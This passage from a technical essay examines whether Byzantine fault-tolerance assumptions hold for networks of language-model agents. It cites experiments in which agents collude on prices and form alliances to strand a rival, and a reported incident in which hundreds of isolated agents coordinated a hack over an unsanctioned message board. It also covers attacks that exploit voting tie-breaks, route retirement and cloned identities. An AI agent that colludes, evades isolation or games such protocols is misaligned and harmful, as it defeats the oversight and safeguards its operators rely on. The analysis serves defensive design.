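| Added advice and a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

The persona may have encouraged collusion, but five runs per prompt are too few to establish this. If three of the ten runs with the added advice would have been collusive regardless of the persona, all three would fall in the persona group by chance about one time in 12.

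The experiment's measure of collusion, price alone, is also weaker than the paper's formal definition, which requires sellers to respond to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable. Three agents with the same prompt might each set a high starting price without any understanding between them. The paper calls the behaviour tacit collusion, but the sellers could message each other openly in every run.

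### Collusion, copying and similar choices

Agents that plan a deviation together can look the same from outside as agents that copy each other or happen to make the same choice. Two changes to an experiment would help distinguish these cases.

| Explanation | If the agents can't see each other's messages or choices | If acting alike no longer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Planned collusion | Stops | Stops |
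| Copying peers | Stops | Continues |
| Similar models choosing alike | Continues | Continues if they share an error, stops if they respond to the same incentive |

The price experiment included neither change, so it can't rule out any of the three. Huang and colleagues found clearer signs of copying in group discussions, where the outcome drifted toward the majority's view even when the moderator initially opposed it. Similar models can also make similar choices without any contact, as the correlated errors on multiple-choice tests showed.

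Another of their experiments provides better evidence of planning. Three agents queued for a processor with 20 cheap hours left, and each needed six hours for the first stage of its job and four for the second. If they kept to the queue, the three first stages would take 18 hours and none of the agents could afford to finish. An agent that had just completed a stage could move another agent, but not itself, to the front. Two agents that helped each other could therefore both finish, leaving no cheap hours for the third.

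In four of six runs, the first agent moved the third ahead of the second. Its stated reasons included "Creating an ally", though in some runs it said it wanted to disrupt its competitors. The third agent returned the favour in four runs, and in one of them called the result a "powerful alliance". When the favours were free, the pair tended to finish and leave the second agent stranded. When each cost $80, the first agent stopped helping once its own job was done. Because the rules made an alliance profitable, these runs show that the agents could find one, but not that they would look for one elsewhere.

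A far larger case occurred outside a designed experiment on collusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, over several days in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages there, and 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's summary of METR's figures in *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

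The agents coordinated through messages for several days, which is evidence of joint planning, but the number involved doesn't show how many planned the attack and how many followed. A designer who assumed isolated agents would have set k at 1. Even the *TRAP* bound would have failed with 700 of 1,200 agents acting together, because it requires colluders to make up less than half of the group.

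## Which assumptions carry over to AI agents

A protocol's guarantee lasts only as long as its assumptions hold, and researchers in distributed computing chose those assumptions with ordinary programs in mind. In an April 2026 survey of 116 papers on agent security, Chu concludes that classical Byzantine guarantees don't apply to networks of language model agents, for three reasons:

- Classical protocols assume deterministic behaviour that others can verify, but a language model's outputs are partly random and its reasoning is opaque.
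- Agents may turn bad gradually, which would defeat a protocol that reacts only when bad behaviour crosses a threshold.
- The number of bad agents can change while the system runs.

The second reason is based on a misunderstanding. An arbitrary relay may forward a thousand messages correctly and falsify the next one, so the model already covers gradual change. The generals' protocol also works without detecting the traitors. The other two reasons point to real problems, but they don't justify such a broad conclusion.

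### The proof attributed to Jo and Park

To support the first reason, Chu says Jo and Park proved that agents with random outputs need verification methods that no classical protocol provides, but their paper contains no such proof. The paper describes and tests DecentLLMs, the system with separate workers and evaluators, which they built largely from classical parts. Agents sign their messages, a Byzantine broadcast protocol gives every evaluator the same answers, and a geometric median limits the effect of dishonest scores.

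To handle random outputs, Jo and Park assume that an honest agent may give a poor answer, but never one stranger than a known probability distribution would predict. The closest they come to Chu's claim is a warning that dishonest evaluators can gain influence when honest scores vary widely. Chu's bibliography lists their paper twice, once with three co-authors who didn't write it.

### Correct agents give the same output

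The generals' protocol doesn't require a predictable commander. He could toss a coin to choose between attack and retreat, and the lieutenants would still agree, because they only have to pass on the order they received and apply the same rule. Similarly, a sourcing agent may word every offer differently, but once its model has written an offer, ordinary software can copy, sign and compare the text. *MIRROR* copies only finished text so that it works however randomly the model writes. It avoids the label "Byzantine fault tolerance" because it protects messages in transit and doesn't make agents agree.

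Another classical technique, state machine replication, does need predictable participants. Several computers run the same program on the same inputs, and the client accepts an answer once enough of them return it. The outputs therefore have to match, and summaries by language models rarely do, even when they are accurate. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) calls this requirement the deterministic-participant assumption. In its example, two agents notice that a disk is running out of space. One deletes a temporary directory and the other clears a cache. Both actions may be fine, but a replication protocol would treat the difference as a fault.

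Chu's first reason therefore applies to replicating a model's work, but not to delivering what the model has written. Even for replication, classical research offers some solutions. Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić (2016), in *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication*, describe several for programs whose outputs vary:

- Every computer runs the operation, and the protocol compares the results. It discards a few odd results, or the whole operation if too many differ. This suits programs that vary only occasionally, so it would reject nearly every free-form summary.
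- One computer acts as leader and makes all the random choices. The others check that its result is valid before they accept it.
- For cryptographic uses, the leader draws its random numbers from a function that lets it prove it didn't pick them. This could also stop a broker from trying fifty seeds and recording only the one it liked best.

The leader approach suits AI agents well because the other agents don't have to write the same text as the leader, and only have to agree on whether to accept its proposal. Suppose the leader reads the signed offers and proposes to buy Y at 110. The others run a fixed check for a cheaper signed offer, find X at 100 and reject the proposal.

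Ordinary code should run these checks and count the votes. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) instead had the models propose numbers and exchange messages to agree on one. A single Byzantine agent was enough to make consensus collapse. The groups in the fault-free tests had 4, 8 or 16 members, and a classical protocol can handle one fault among four. The experiment tested small models improvising a protocol, so its results aren't evidence against the classical guarantee.

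### A correct output can be recognised

The leader approach works only if the other agents can tell a valid output from an invalid one. He and Yu define a set of admissible outputs for each situation, and an agent is correct if its action and reasons belong to the set. Classical computing is the special case in which the set has one member. The definition is sensible but abstract, and in practice they rely on a quorum of independent verifiers to decide which outputs are admissible.

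Language models used as verifiers may disagree widely. In one of Jo and Park's tests, eight honest evaluators gave the same correct answer scores from 19 to 100 and one of the wrong answers scores from 17 to 94.

Software that compares meanings doesn't solve this either. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) studied committees of agents that each gave a verdict on a claim, with written reasons. The software represented each text as a direction, with similar meanings pointing in similar directions, and accepted texts within 37° of a central direction. The attackers gave the same verdict as most honest agents but corrupted the reasoning. Half of the honest texts lay more than 30° from the centre of the honest texts and a tenth more than 57°, while the median attack lay between 33° and 49° from it, depending on the type of attack. A cutoff strict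 enough to exclude most attacks would also have excluded many honest texts. This measurement covered only 40 attacks on ten tasks.

A stricter output format helped much more than a better cutoff. It reduced the spread of honest texts by a factor of twenty but left the attacks as far from the centre as before, so the attacks stood out. A buyer can do the same by asking the broker for a seller, a price and an expiry date in fixed fields instead of a paragraph.

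Attackers can also exploit disagreement among honest agents in the vote itself. Xu and colleagues found that their own protocol let two attackers decide the verdict when eight honest agents split 5–3. The attackers voted with the minority to produce a 5–5 tie, which the published tie-break rule resolved in the minority's favour. The protocol certified the result as valid. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote.

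The assumption holds best for plain delivery, where the correct output is what the source sent. It also holds for prices and other facts that code can check. When a relay summarizes forty pages, a designer can have it attach the original and check a few important facts, but can't expect a protocol to certify the rest of the summary.

### The number of bad agents stays within a limit

Byzantine protocols need only an upper limit, t, on the number of bad agents, although Chu writes that they assume a fixed, known number. Chu is right, however, that a limit chosen in advance can fail when a malicious message spreads from agent to agent.

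Restarting agents from a clean copy can limit how many are compromised at once. Suppose a group of ten agents tolerates three faults, and a malicious message that has compromised one agent spreads to another every ten minutes. Four agents are compromised after half an hour, so the operator needs to restart the group more often than that. The operator also has to clear any malicious text from the agents' memory and standing instructions.

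Removing suspect routes can help an attacker. *MIRROR*'s software retires any route that disagrees with the majority, including one that misses the deadline. An attacker who controls two of five routes can delay an honest route until the software retires it. If no honest route replaces it, the attacker controls two of the remaining four, and the honest routes no longer form a majority.

### Identities cannot be multiplied

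A quorum is a count of participants, so it fails if one participant can pose as many. Cachin and colleagues assume a known group of computers that received their secret keys from a trusted party beforehand. Blockchains that anyone can join use other methods, such as proof of work, which makes influence depend on computing power rather than the number of accounts.

AI agents make false identities easy to create, because an operator can start another copy of an agent in seconds. Without signatures, agreement is guaranteed only if the total number of agents is more than three times the number of false ones, so ten honest agents can tolerate four false agents but not five. Signatures don't stop an operator from adding false agents, because each copy can have its own valid key.

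The assumption is reasonable inside one company, which knows which agents it has started, although an agent that can launch subagents could still use them to give itself extra votes. It's much weaker between companies. Ko and colleagues describe teams that form for a single task and admit agents that nobody has vetted. They also warn that colluding agents can represent enough companies to outvote an honest minority, so checking who owns each agent doesn't remove the risk of collusion.

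The usual fix is to count owners instead of agents. A buyer can give each verified company one vote, no matter how many agents it runs, and count subagents together with the agent that launched them.

### Agents fail independently

The Byzantine theorems hold whenever at most t participants are faulty, even if all t fail for the same reason. When designers choose t, however, they need to assume that failures are independent.

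If seven agents each fail 5% of the time, a system that tolerates two faults will exceed that limit about 0.4% of the time when the failures are independent, but 5% of the time when all seven always fail together.

This assumption is the weakest of the five discussed so far. He and Yu give the example of three monitoring agents from one model family that all mistake a brief network delay for broken hardware and trigger an unnecessary switch to a backup. As with redundant judgements, the fix is to give the agents different evidence as well as different models.

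### A rational agent has a stable, known utility

The self-interested model doesn't need a limit on the number of selfish relays. Instead, the designer has to know what each relay wants. With an AI relay, it may be unclear whose interest that is:

- The operator of the broker's agent wants the commission of 10 on Y.
- The prompt may tell the agent to maximise commissions, or to find the buyer the best deal.
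- Training may have left the model with tendencies of its own, such as a reluctance to state false prices or a preference for confident descriptions.

A tester could separate these by changing one at a time. If the agent starts to misreport X when the prompt mentions a commission that nobody pays, it is responding to the prompt. If the operator earns a commission but the agent isn't told about it, the agent's reports shouldn't change until the operator edits the prompt or switches models. Any slant that remains when no commission is paid or mentioned comes from training or from the offers themselves.

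These interests can also change. An operator can replace the model overnight, and a penalty that deterred the old model may not deter the new one. Ko and colleagues also raise the possibility, without a measured example, that agents from several companies learn from shared feedback and that one company could then distort the goals of all of them.

Evidence is mixed on whether language models act consistently on payoffs. In the audit experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models almost always chose the most profitable report when given a table of payoffs, but often failed to work it out from a description of the rules. A study of cooperation found even larger differences between models.

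### The Stag Hunt experiment

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had language models from six families play 720 trials of a four-player Stag Hunt, a standard game about trust. Each trial had five rounds. In each round, every player broadcast one word and then chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four chose the stag, each earned 10 points. A player who hunted a hare always earned 3, and a player who hunted the stag earned nothing if anyone else hunted a hare. The researchers told each model in its prompt that its only goal was to maximise its own score, and each model could see what everyone had said and done in earlier rounds.

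In some trials, a script that always said "stag" but hunted a hare replaced one of the four models. Without the script, all four models hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. With it, the stag hunt could never succeed, because the game requires all four players to take part. The other three models chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round. This fell to 43% in the second round, after they had seen the script hunt a hare, and was still 38% in the fifth.

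Hunting the stag makes sense only if the chance that everyone else will hunt it too is above 30%. That is hard to believe when one player has broken its word in every round. The table shows how often each model gave up on the stag for good, including when it never tried. The first column combines three different line-ups of models.

| Model | Groups of four | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 45 of 45 trials | 17 of 17 |
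| DeepSeek-V3 | 34 of 34 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-4o | 27 of 27 | 5 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 17 | 8 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11 of 44 | 0 of 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 13 | 1 of 18 |

A player that hunts the stag once and then hunts hares earns an average of 2.4 points per round. In the first line-up, Mixtral and DeepSeek averaged 2.42, while Qwen and Llama averaged 0.45. In one trial, Qwen wrote in the fifth round that another player kept hunting hares, but still hunted the stag because the players' words suggested growing trust.

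A single test isn't enough. In a stag hunt, GPT-4o always gave up on the stag in groups of four but usually didn't in groups of six, although the payoffs were the same.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. When the models could see only their two neighbours' words, they chose the stag 35% of the time if the prompt told them about this limit and every time if it didn't. El Mir and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' worries about players they couldn't see. But the prompt that disclosed the limit also asked "Is it safe to cooperate?", which may have caused the worry. A rational player could also respond this way, since hunting hares is the best choice for anyone who expects the others to hunt them. Still, a designer who knew only the payoffs couldn't have predicted the change.

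Most of these models are now old, and one small game can't establish how a broker's agent would treat a commission. The experiment does show that telling a model to maximise its score doesn't guarantee that it will. If a relay ignores payoffs in tests, a designer should assume it may behave arbitrarily and not rely on fines to control it.

### How the word "Byzantine" has stretched

El Mir and colleagues call their scripted player Byzantine, although it follows one fixed strategy. They describe its behaviour as strategic rather than arbitrary. A system that copes with this player might still fail against one that behaves well for three rounds before misbehaving.

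Lee and colleagues instead extend the term "Byzantine" to "faulty" agents that follow the protocol but give wrong answers because they lack the ability or make a mistake. In the original problem, a general who honestly reports a mistaken opinion is still loyal, because loyalty only requires following the protocol. Under the wider definition, the number of Byzantine agents depends on the question, so no single limit on that number fits the group. For example, all seven agents in a group may be reliable on an easy problem and Byzantine on a hard one.

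*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats the same kind of mistake as a crash, the mildest fault in the classical theory, and concludes that 2t + 1 agents are enough instead of 3t + 1. For two faults, that means five agents instead of seven. But unlike a crashed computer, a mistaken model still returns an answer, which may look as good as any other. The smaller number can still be enough for a different reason. If a trusted program collects the answers and the correct ones match, they form a majority of the 2t + 1 even when t agents give false answers.

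Different definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. Chu considers Byzantine guarantees inapplicable to language model agents, while Zheng and colleagues conclude from their experiments that these agents are more reliable than traditional ones from a Byzantine perspective. The faulty agents in those experiments seem to have been weak models rather than deliberately deceptive ones.

### Matching a threat model to a deployment

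The answers depend heavily on who owns the agents and which models they run on. The table gives a starting point for four common cases, and its last column applies each case to the buyer choosing between X at 100 and Y at 110.

| Deployment | Threat model | First defence | In the broker example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, one model | Honest but faulty relays that share their errors, and that one malicious message could take over | Keep originals where the recipient's software can read them | The buyer runs every agent itself, and its software reads both prices from the sourcing agent's file |
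| One owner, several models | Up to t arbitrary relays, with some shared errors | Compare reports from agents that use different models and different evidence | One agent reads the quotation and another the seller's price list, and software compares the prices |
| Several owners | Self-interested relays that may collude, and a few arbitrary ones | Signatures from the source, then random audits with penalties for the owner | The sourcing agent signs both offers as one message, and the buyer phones the seller of X after some deals |
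| Open network | Arbitrary relays with any number of identities | Verify owners before counting or trusting anything | The buyer accepts offers only from sellers it has verified, and gives each brokerage company one vote |

An agent that reads web pages or outside documents can be dangerous even if the buyer owns it, because an attacker may take control of it through a hidden instruction. Systems in the first two rows therefore need limits on what each agent can do as well as checks on what it forwards. A designer should also choose a stricter row when a single bad decision would be disastrous, since audits and penalties work only after the decision has been made.

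The original broker belongs in the third row. It works for another company and has a known reason to favour Y, so the buyer should start with the signed message. If the sourcing agent can't sign, the buyer has to rely on phone calls and the threat of lost business. If anyone can register as a broker, that threat works only if the buyer also verifies each company.
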